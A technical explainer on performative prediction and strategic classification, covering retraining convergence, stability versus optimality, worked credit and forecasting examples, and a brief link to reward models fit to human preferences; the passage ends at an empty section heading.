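# Performative Prediction and Strategic Classification as Models of How People Respond to Learned Systems

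## Predictions that change the data they are tested on

Performative prediction is a machine learning framework for models whose deployment changes the population they make predictions about. A credit score affects the interest rate a borrower pays, and so the borrower's chance of default. A traffic forecast sends drivers onto the road it shows as clear. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) set out the framework mathematically. Strategic classification, an older line of work, concerns one source of such change, in which people who know the rule used to classify them alter their features to get a better result. Both are relevant to reward models, which developers fit to human judgements in order to train language models, because a deployed system has often influenced the people making those judgements.

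### One fixed distribution, and a bank that disturbs it

Ordinary supervised learning begins with examples Z = (X, Y), where X stands for the features of a case and Y for its outcome. The learner assumes that all examples come from one distribution D. A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts an example, and the learner chooses the parameters with the lowest expected loss, also known as the risk:

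θ_SL = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], for Z from D.

In this formula, θ does not affect D. This is why a held-out test set is informative. If future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, the loss on past cases not used to train the model is a fair estimate of its future loss.

Suppose a bank fits such a model to its past loans, where X holds income, number of credit lines and payment history, and Y equals 1 if the borrower defaulted. The bank then uses the model to decide who gets a loan and at what rate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems that can follow. The first is that borrowers with a high predicted risk may get higher interest rates, which make default more likely even though the borrowers' features haven't changed, so the model now underestimates their risk. The bank could perhaps fix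 this by making its predictions depend on the interest rate. The second is that applicants may change their features in response to the model, for example by changing their payment patterns. This is harder to deal with because the correlations in the historical data may then no longer hold.

The bank's test set would show neither effect, since every loan in it predates the model. The effects appear only after deployment, as an unexplained shift in the data, and the usual response is to retrain. The model itself causes at least part of that shift, but practitioners' usual view of the problem leaves this out. Perdomo and colleagues observe that they tend to regard it as a cat-and-mouse game with a moving target.

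### Can a published forecast come true?

Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he argued that a forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity, which changes the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on to Dover, and so on without end.

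Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper that year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no influence on events, from a public one, which may influence them greatly, and asked whether a public prediction can influence behaviour and still prove correct. They studied prices. If producers expect a large price increase, they expand supply, and the price rises less than they expected, as Majumdar (1998) explains in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*. Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner or towards the underdog.

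Suppose the outcome is a single number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows its publication. If R is continuous, elementary calculus is enough to prove that some forecast p* satisfies R(p*) = p*.

To prove it, define g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. The outcome lies between 0 and 1, so g(0) = R(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = R(1) − 1 ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem gives a point p* where g(p*) = 0, so the outcome equals the forecast. For several variables, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the intermediate value theorem.

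An election forecast illustrates the theorem. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, because some voters switch to the underdog. A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, since the candidate then wins 55%. Publishing 55% is also wrong, since the candidate then wins 57.5%. A forecast of 56⅔% is exactly right, because it lowers the candidate's share by 3⅓ points.

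This refutes the claim that a public forecast must defeat itself, but it is less help to an actual forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that computing p* requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the voters in the example reacted half as strongly, the right forecast would be 58%, and a pollster who misjudged how far they believed the forecast would publish the wrong figure. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of general equilibrium under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

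Continuity also matters. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 if it is ½ or more, so any fixed forecast is wrong. A forecaster can do better by randomizing. If the forecaster publishes ½ half of the time and a number just below ½ otherwise, the average outcome is ½ and the average forecast is almost ½. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much stronger result. For outcomes in a bounded range, and with no continuity assumption, a learner can efficiently find randomized predictions that match outcomes on average, both overall and across a rich collection of subgroups and forecast levels. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The theorem covers the case in which predictions change outcomes but not features.

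Perdomo also shows that predictions can match outcomes in this sense and still explain none of their variance, so such a guarantee may be of little use. As an extreme case, suppose forecasts are wholly self-fulfilling, so that whatever probability the forecaster announces becomes the true one. Announcing ½ for everybody is then perfectly calibrated but no more informative than tossing a coin, while announcing 0 or 1 would be equally calibrated and right every time. Coming true is therefore a weak requirement when predictions shape outcomes, although the debate that Morgenstern began took it for granted as the mark of a good prediction. One also needs some way to compare the worlds that different predictions would bring about.

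### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists described the same difficulty in policymaking in the 1970s. Early in the decade, central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each chose the measure of money that had previously had the most stable relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of the relations between money and incomes had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. This led Charles Goodhart to remark at a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a throwaway line based on only limited observation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name more broadly, to any metric that people optimize past the point where doing so still helps.

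Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* argued that a change of policy changes the parameters of an economic model, because those parameters summarize the decision rules of consumers and firms, and those rules depend on what people expect. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. Its leading example is the Phillips curve, the historical relation between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's version, only unexpected price movements affect output. The data will show a stable trade-off between inflation and output while average inflation stays about the same, but a government that permanently raises inflation gains no output, because people come to expect the higher rate. Such a model may forecast the next few quarters well, as Lucas granted the models of the day did, but that success is no evidence about what a different policy would do.

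Goodhart regards his law as containing the core of the Lucas critique, and both fit the applicants who rearrange their finances to score better on a bank's model. Performativity is broader than either because it includes cases where no one is trying to manipulate anything. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that congests the fastest road by directing a concert crowd onto it.

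### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues carry these concerns into machine learning with a single change to the supervised setting. In place of the fixed distribution D they put a distribution map, which assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of data that appears after its deployment. The expected loss on that data is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], for Z from D(θ).

A model's parameters affect its performative risk through both the loss and the data distribution, so changing them can lower the risk through either. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data its deployment produces, and performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk.

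Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several ways in which performative prediction differs from the setting of 1954. A model makes separate predictions about many individuals, whose reactions add up, whereas in the earlier setting one central forecast about the aggregate economy moved events. The available models may also be too simple to predict perfectly, so the question becomes how low the loss can go rather than whether a forecast comes exactly true. Features can also change, as well as outcomes.

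The map is very general because it does not specify why people react, but it assumes that deployment is the only cause of change and that the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of when the institution deploys it or what it deployed before. The framework must be extended to cover a population that adapts slowly or remembers last year's model. The learner usually does not know the map and can observe D(θ) only for models it has deployed.

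To prove anything about retraining, one has to limit how violently the data can react. Perdomo and colleagues say that a distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right side uses the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ on the left is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, higher where data are more common, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. W₁ is 100 if every applicant's reported income rises by $100, and 1 if only one applicant in a hundred reports $100 more.

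Sensitivity ε bounds how far the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. If ε = 0, the distribution never moves and the problem is ordinary supervised learning. The example in which outcomes jump at a forecast of ½ has no finite sensitivity, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can move all the probability from 1 to 0. ε also depends on the units used for features and parameters, so a "small" ε means little until it is compared with other properties of the problem.

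### A coin whose bias depends on the prediction

The simplest worked example in Perdomo and colleagues is a coin whose bias depends partly on what the model predicts. The feature X is either 1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 0 or 1, with

P(Y = 1 | X) = ½ + μX + εθX.

The model predicts the probability ½ + θX, with θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared difference between this prediction and Y. The number μ measures the connection between feature and outcome that would exist without any model. The term εθX is the effect of the prediction. To keep the outcome probabilities between 0 and 1, μ lies between 0 and ½ and ε is smaller than ½ − μ.

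One can read the coin as a stylized loan. Here X = 1 stands for a poor payment history, X = −1 for a good one, and Y = 1 for default. A larger θ means the bank separates the two groups more sharply. It charges the first group more, which causes some of its members to default, and charges the second less, which keeps some of its members from defaulting.

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. The bank starts with θ = 0, which predicts ½ for everyone and so has no effect. At this stage, 70% of borrowers with a poor history default, and 30% of those with a good history do. Supervised learning on these data gives θ = μ = 0.2, a model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3, exactly matching the observed default rates. Once the bank deploys it, the default rate rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74 in the first group and falls to 0.26 in the second, so the model's predictions are now off by 0.04 in each group.

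In the coin example, ε is both the strength of the feedback and the sensitivity. If θ changes to θ′, a share ε|θ − θ′| of the borrowers in each group switches between repaying and defaulting. Each switch is a move of distance 1, so the earth mover's distance between the two distributions is exactly ε|θ − θ′|.

### Reward models and the people behind them

A reward model predicts human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which annotators see a prompt x and two responses and choose the better one. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the annotator prefers the answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" to "Jacob Zuma". The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response y has a hidden score r(x, y) and people prefer response a to response b with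 probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Because only differences between scores matter, adding the same constant to every score has no effect on the data. Developers fit r to the comparisons and then train a policy, the system that writes the responses, to score highly under the fitted r, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. They can then collect new comparisons on the trained policy's outputs, refit the reward model, and repeat the process.

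From the second round onwards, the distribution of comparisons depends on the policy the developers deployed. The policy determines which responses people compare, and people who have used the system for some time may judge differently because of it. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for either influence. It represents the scores as fixed facts about people, which their choices reveal with some noise.

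In the coin example, an analyst who arrives after deployment finds that 74% of borrowers with a poor history default, and can fit that figure perfectly. A perfect fit does not show that 70 of those points come from the borrowers and 4 from the bank's prediction. Data from a second deployment with a different θ would separate the two, but only because the analyst in this example already knows the form of the equation. For human preferences that form is unknown, so it is unclear how much the choices people make under a deployed system reflect the people and how much the system.

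## Repeated retraining and the stable models it can reach

The bank in the coin example deployed θ = 0.2 and then found its predictions off by 0.04 in each group. Its natural response is to refit the model to the new data. But deploying the refitted model changes the data again, so one refit is not enough. Repeated retraining means going round this loop: an institution deploys a model, collects the data that result, fits a new model to them and deploys that. In the exact version, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, the institution sees the whole distribution in every round and finds the best model for it:

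θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], for Z from D(θₜ).

The institution chooses the new model using data collected under the old model θₜ, as though the data would stay the same after the change.

Under squared loss, the best model for the coin predicts the observed default rates, so G(θ) = μ + εθ. With μ = ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 produces 0.2, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. The distance to 0.25 shrinks by a factor of five each round. At θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, the model predicts a 75% default rate for borrowers with a poor payment history, and 75% of them default, so refitting returns the same model. A model with G(θ) = θ is called performatively stable.

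A stable model resembles the self-consistent forecast of Grunberg and Modigliani, but to compute that forecast, their forecaster had to know how people would respond. The bank knows neither μ nor ε and reaches a stable model by retraining. A stable model's predictions can also be wrong, as long as no other available model does better on the data the stable model produces.

Feedback can also oppose the predictions instead of reinforcing them as in the coin example. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes an app that forecasts travel time on a fixed route from the weather. A long forecast keeps drivers away, which shortens the trip. Suppose rain adds 10 minutes when the app forecasts no delay, and each minute of forecast delay removes half a minute of actual delay. Retraining then gives delay forecasts of 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25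 and 6.875 minutes, which alternate above and below the stable value of 6⅔.

### Why retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and the data do not react too strongly. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that its slope rises by at least γ for each unit increase in θ, as in a bowl with no flat stretches. It must also be β-jointly smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β when either the parameters or the data point moves by one unit. If the distribution map is ε-sensitive as well, then for any two deployed models θ and θ′,

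‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

When ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Repeated retraining therefore converges to a unique stable model from every starting point.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single parameter. Let f(φ) be the expected loss of a model φ on the data D(θ), and let h(φ) be its expected loss on D(θ′). Then f has its minimum at G(θ), and h has its minimum at G(θ′). The slope of f is zero at G(θ), and strong convexity makes its size grow by at least γ per unit of distance from there, so at G(θ′) its size is at least γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)|. The slope of h is zero at G(θ′), so the two slopes differ there by at least this much.

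But the slopes of f and h at G(θ′) cannot differ by much, because each is an average of the slope of the loss at G(θ′), over D(θ) for f and over D(θ′) for h. By joint smoothness, moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. Reshaping D(θ) into D(θ′) takes at most ε|θ − θ′| of earth moving, so the averages differ by at most εβ|θ − θ′|. Together the two bounds give γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ εβ|θ − θ′|, and dividing by γ gives the theorem. With several parameters, gradients replace slopes, and a minimum at the edge of the allowed range needs a little extra care.

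Convergence then follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. Each retraining step is at most εβ/γ times as long as the previous one, so the models approach a limit, and that limit is stable. The stable model is unique because retraining brings any two different models closer together but doesn't move a stable one.

In the coin example, β and γ both equal 2, so the factor is ε = 0.2, which is the rate at which the distance shrank. Convergence slows sharply as the factor approaches 1. Going from a distance of 0.25 to within 0.001 of the stable model takes 4 rounds with a factor of 0.2, 53 with a factor of 0.9, and 550 with a factor of 0.99. The condition holds when ε is less than γ/β. An institution cannot meet it by changing units, because rescaling the parameters does not change εβ/γ, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out.

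### Ways for retraining to fail

Perdomo and colleagues also give counterexamples showing that retraining can fail when any one of the conditions is missing. For strong convexity, they use the linear loss ℓ = βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining never moves towards it. A linear loss has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move its minimum from one end of the range to the other. In ordinary supervised learning, strong convexity generally just makes training faster.

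Retraining can fail to converge when the loss has a kink and is therefore not smooth. One example is the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. If C is large enough, retraining from θ = 2 alternates between θ = −1/(2ε) and θ = 2, for any ε above zero.

The squared loss (y − θ)² with y = 1 + εθ illustrates feedback that is too strong. Here β = γ, so the theorem requires ε < 1. If ε = 1, every round adds 1 to θ and no stable model exists. If ε = 2, retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, moving further from the stable model at −1. In the earlier example where outcomes jump at a forecast of ½, retraining alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists.

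A stable model can exist under weaker conditions than retraining needs to reach it. Perdomo and colleagues show that one exists whenever the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set. The linear loss satisfies these conditions.

A penalty on large parameters increases γ, which can help retraining converge, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that it can also eliminate the equilibria worth finding. Adding a penalty of θ² to the coin example speeds up convergence, so that each round of retraining leaves a tenth of the remaining distance to the stable model instead of a fifth. But it also lowers the stable model from θ = 0.25 to about 0.11. This model predicts a 61% default rate for a group in which 72% default, and further retraining will not correct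 the error.

### Gradient steps and limited data

Few institutions can find the exact minimum of a loss over a whole population. A cheaper method is repeated gradient descent, which takes one step downhill on the current data and then deploys the result:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(Z; θₜ)], for Z from D(θₜ),

where η is the step size. The gradient ignores the effect of θ on the data, so the method looks for a stable model and not for the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues could prove that it converges only for weaker feedback than exact retraining tolerates, at best ε < γ/(β + γ), and they left open whether the gap was real. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it was not. With a suitable step size, gradient descent converges whenever ε < γ/β, provided the stable model is not on the edge of the parameter range. At or above γ/β it can fail with any choice of step sizes.

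A geometric argument, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take from Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, explains why the method still approaches the stable model θ_PS as the data shift. Let g be the gradient at the current model on the current data, and g* the gradient at the same model on the data that θ_PS would produce. Following g* would lead to θ_PS, but the institution can only observe g. The reasoning in the contraction proof gives ‖g − g*‖ ≤ εβ‖θₜ − θ_PS‖, and strong convexity gives ‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ‖g*‖/γ. Together, these bounds give ‖g − g*‖ ≤ r‖g*‖, where r = εβ/γ.

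If both gradients are drawn as arrows from the same point, the tip of g lies within a circle of radius r‖g*‖ around the tip of g*. The angle between the arrows is greatest when g is tangent to the circle. Its sine is then r, so its cosine is at least √(1 − r²) in every case. For r = ½ the arrows are at most 30° apart, and for any r below 1 they are less than 90° apart, so any short enough step makes progress. The error also shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance.

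An institution also has only a sample from each D(θₜ). Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on samples gets within a distance δ of the stable model with high probability if ε < γ/(2β), but the number of records they require in each round grows like (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the number of dimensions of the data. With ten features and one outcome, halving δ multiplies that number by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Their proof requires so many records because it needs the sample to be close to the population in earth mover's distance, which takes a very large sample when the data has many dimensions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this by analyzing the gradient updates directly, and they prove convergence even for a learner that sees one record at a time.

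### How often to deploy

Under performativity, deploying a model changes the data, so it matters whether the institution deploys the intermediate models, unlike in ordinary training. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules. Under "greedy deploy", the institution releases a new model after every record. Under "lazy deploy", it makes many updates on data from the same deployed model before releasing the next one. The number of updates after the kth deployment grows like k^α, for some α > 0 that the institution chooses.

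To bring the expected squared distance from the stable model down to δ, greedy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ records and as many deployments. Lazy deploy needs about 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and 1/δ^(1 + 1/α) records. For δ = 1/10,000, and ignoring constants, the costs are:

| Schedule | Deployments | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
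| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

The constants still matter because they depend on the strength of the feedback. In the bound for greedy deploy, feedback replaces γ with γ − εβ, and the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of that difference. If εβ is 90% of γ, greedy deploy may need about a hundred times as many rounds as it would without feedback. Lazy deploy comes close to exact retraining, so feedback slows it less, though it still needs at least as many deployments as exact retraining. In simulations where the learner estimates a mean that moves with its own estimate, greedy deploy did better under weak feedback and lazy deploy did better under strong feedback.

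The table also leaves out the engineering work each deployment takes and the burden on people who have to adapt to each new model, both of which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention. A bank that has plenty of records but can change its lending rule only once a quarter would have good reason to deploy lazily.

### A simulated bank

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They used 18,357 records from a public credit data set, each with ten features, and about 45% of the records were defaults. Applicants could change three features: their use of existing credit lines, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. The bank fitted a logistic regression, in which a higher score θ·x means a higher predicted risk of default. Each applicant chose new features x′ to minimize θ·x′ + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), where the second term penalizes larger changes. Setting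 the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − εθ for the three features. These changes did not affect whether the applicant defaulted. If two models differ by one unit, each applicant's responses to them are at most ε apart, so ε also bounds the sensitivity of the distribution map.

The bank's loss included a penalty that made γ equal to 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, while β was at least 2. The theorem therefore covered only values of ε below about 0.027. Of the values tried, only 0.01 qualified, and none met the paper's stricter condition for gradient descent. Both methods still converged when ε was small, with exact retraining taking only a few rounds, and both diverged when ε was large. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the same simulator with ε = 100, about 10,000 times the theoretical limit. They found the stable model by running exact retraining until it converged, and showed that lazy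 deploy approached it much faster than greedy deploy.

The limit is exact because retraining fails to converge for some problem right at it, but the bank's problem was evidently far from this worst case. One reason is that γ includes only the penalty's curvature. The logistic loss adds more, about ¼ for a feature with unit variance when predictions are near ½, but the theorem leaves this out because it vanishes for extreme predictions. The bound also assumes that people move in whichever direction disturbs the fit most. An institution that fails the condition therefore learns little about whether its retraining will converge.

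The simulation is also simpler than a real loan market because every applicant shifts by the same amount, and a logistic regression with an unpenalized intercept could undo such a shift completely. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records a distribution map from real deployments. Such a data set would cover only the models somebody had deployed, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. The experiments therefore show how retraining behaves under an assumed response, but not how real applicants respond.

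### Populations that react slowly

The distribution map describes a population that has finished reacting to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model works. Defaults also take years to observe. They know of no way for an institution that can learn only from real deployments to avoid the wait.

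*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the framework by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, under which the new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution: Dₜ = Tr(θₜ, Dₜ₋₁). An equilibrium is a model θ and a distribution Q such that deploying θ leaves Q unchanged, Tr(θ, Q) = Q, and θ is the best model for Q. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for retraining, and for a lazier variant of it, to converge to an equilibrium. It also uses the framework to study groups that differ in how quickly they gain the information and resources to respond.

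To see the effect of delay in the coin example, suppose that in each round half of the borrowers come to reflect the current model, while the rest stay as they were. Retraining now gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.232 and 0.239. These values still approach the stable model, 0.25, but each round closes only 40% of the gap instead of 80%. If only 1% of borrowers adjust in each round, the first refit after deploying 0.2 gives 0.2004. A bank that saw such a small change might well conclude that its model was stable, even though its borrowers had barely begun to react.

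People may also remember models that the institution withdrew long ago. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on the entire history of deployed models, a setting meant to include recommender systems. A single stable model may then be too strong a requirement. The paper instead defines a performatively stable sequence, in which no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the deployed models produced. The models in such a sequence may keep changing indefinitely.

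### Neural networks

The contraction theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, observe that the loss is usually convex in the predictions. Squared error, for example, is a parabola in the predicted value, however complicated the network. They also argue that people generally react to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. So they let the data depend on the prediction function and measure distances between models by how much their predictions differ.

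Retraining then converges to a unique stable set of predictions if √(Cε)·M/γ < 1, where γ is the curvature of the loss in the predictions, M is the maximum size of its gradient, and C limits how much rarer any kind of case can become after deployment. Convergence is exact if the average of any two available prediction functions is also available. Real networks get close to the stable predictions if the loss is squared error and the condition is made twice as strict, and they get closer as they become better at approximating arbitrary functions.

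The sensitivity ε has a different meaning in this result because Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the data by the chi-squared divergence, which compares how common each kind of case is before and after deployment. The divergence is infinite if a new kind of case appears, so the result allows deployment to make some applications more common and others rarer, but not to create new kinds of application. They show that the result fails under earth mover's distance, where retraining can oscillate for any ε even with the other assumptions kept.

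Their experiment used the same public credit data and a two-layer network with six hidden units. An applicant with predicted risk f was rejected with probability f + δ, and rejected applicants replaced their changeable features with those of another applicant chosen at random. The theory guaranteed convergence for δ above about 0.67, and the network converged at 0.7 and 0.9. At those values, however, every applicant had at least a 70% chance of rejection whatever the network predicted, so the predictions could influence only a limited part of the response. The result shows in principle that convergence does not require convexity in the parameters, but it is weak evidence about large networks whose predictions matter a great deal to people.

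Retraining can also tolerate somewhat stronger feedback if it includes older data. In a closely related setting, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that fitting each model to the average of the last two data sets raises the limit on the contraction factor from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155. The travel-time app suggests why this can help. If each minute of forecast delay removed a full minute of actual delay, retraining on the latest data alone would give forecasts of 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on. Fitting to the last two rounds damps these swings, giving 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25 and 5.6, which approach the stable value of 5.

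### Finding stable models under stronger feedback

Cleverer methods probably cannot extend these gains to much stronger feedback in general. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and the PPAD-complete ones are the hardest in it. They include finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, and computer scientists doubt that any of them can be solved efficiently.

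Suppose the loss is ½‖θ − z‖² and deploying θ produces the single data point z = g(θ). Retraining sets the next model to g(θ), so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of g. Let T be any map whose fixed points are hard to find, and let g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ) for a small λ. This g has the same fixed points as T, but it moves each model only slightly and its sensitivity is barely above 1. An efficient way to find stable models when the sensitivity is just above the threshold would therefore also find the fixed points of T.

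Because g moves a model only λ times as far as T does, a model that is nearly stable under g may be far from stable under T. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for cases where εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a small enough amount relative to the desired precision, so a tiny excess makes the problem hard only when the answer must be very precise. Outside those cases, if the parameters must stay within a box, the problem stays hard even with squared loss and a response that is linear apart from a constant. A method that learns only by deploying models and refitting may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

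These are worst-case results, and finding a stable model was not hard in the bank simulation at ε = 100. The proofs use response maps built to be hard, and loan applicants may respond much more regularly. The complexity of finding a stable model for strategic classification in its usual form is still open, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that this case is easier.

### From a sample to the population

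Li and colleagues (2025, cited in Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, *Performative Learning Theory*, 2026) proved a central limit theorem for the gap between a model retrained on samples and the one that unlimited data would have given. If θ̂ₜ is the model after t rounds of retraining on samples of size n, and θₜ is the model after t rounds on the whole population, then √n(θ̂ₜ − θₜ) approaches a normal distribution as n grows, with a covariance that can be identified from the data. A bank could use this to put a confidence interval around each coefficient in each round. The theorem assumes that the population reacts fully to the latest model and has no memory of earlier ones.

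Rodemann and colleagues study a harder case, in which the people in the sample and the people in the wider population may react differently. For example, a company might test a routing app on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave in ways that make the predictions come true, and the wider population then does the opposite. Retraining on the test drivers would make the model look better and better without preparing it for the release.

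Their bounds on the damage depend on the share of the sample that changed its behaviour in response to the predictions, which the company can observe, and they weaken as this share grows. They illustrate the trade-off with German labour market records from 1975 to 2017, for a model that decides which job seekers receive training. When the agency uses its predictions to assign more people to training, it changes more lives but can guarantee less about how accurate the model will be for everyone else.

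### What the retraining test can detect

Stability has the practical advantage that an institution can check for it by collecting data under the deployed model, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether the deployed model does just as well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that no such check exists for performative optimality, because data from one deployment do not generally show how another model would perform once deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues draw the same contrast, describing stability as a property of a single model and optimality as requiring a comparison of every model on the data it would produce.

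Passing the test therefore means only that the current data do not refute the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Convergence also removes the evidence of feedback. While the bank in the coin example was still retraining, default rates moved after every deployment, and the bank could have noticed its own influence. At θ = 0.25 the rates stop moving, and the data look exactly as they would if μ were 0.25 and predictions had no effect on anyone. Similarly, if a reward model stays the same when developers refit it to choices between its own policy's outputs, it may have captured what people want, or it may have helped produce the choices that confirm it.

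When feedback is strong, very different models can be stable. Setting μ = 0 and ε = 1 in the coin example gives the wholly self-fulfilling forecasts described earlier. Then G(θ) = θ, and every model with θ between 0 and ½ is stable. The expected squared loss is ¼ at θ = 0 and zero at θ = ½, but a bank that starts at θ = 0 stays there when it retrains.

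## The model with the lowest loss after people respond

Retraining does not generally find the performatively optimal model. To find it, a bank has to compare models by their performative risk, which is each model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Let R(φ, θ) be the expected loss of a model θ on D(φ), the data that appear after we deploy φ. Retraining keeps φ, and therefore the data, fixed and minimizes R(φ, θ) over θ. The performative risk is PR(θ) = R(θ, θ), so when we search for the model that minimizes it, the data change with each model we consider.

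### The optimum in the coin example

Take a borrower with a poor payment history, X = 1. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θ, while the true probability is ½ + q, where q = μ + εθ. The expected squared loss is the variance of the outcome, ¼ − q², plus the squared gap between the prediction and the true probability, (q − θ)². By symmetry the loss is the same for X = −1. Adding the two parts gives

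PR(θ) = ¼ − 2qθ + θ² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

For ε below ½ this is a parabola with its lowest point at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), whereas the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε). The table compares three models for μ = ε = 0.2 and gives default rates for borrowers with a poor history. The model that ignores the response is the best fit to data from before any deployment.

| Model | θ | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Squared gap | Variance | Performative risk |
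|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss but the least accurate predicted default rates. It predicts 83.3% for a group in which 76.7% default. Exaggerating the difference between the groups also widens it, which moves both groups' default rates closer to 0% or 100% and makes outcomes easier to predict. Compared with the stable model, poor calibration adds 0.0044 to the bank's loss and lower variance subtracts 0.0086. An auditor would call the optimal model overconfident and recommend a refit, which would reduce θ to 0.267 and raise the bank's loss to 0.186.

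### Learning and steering

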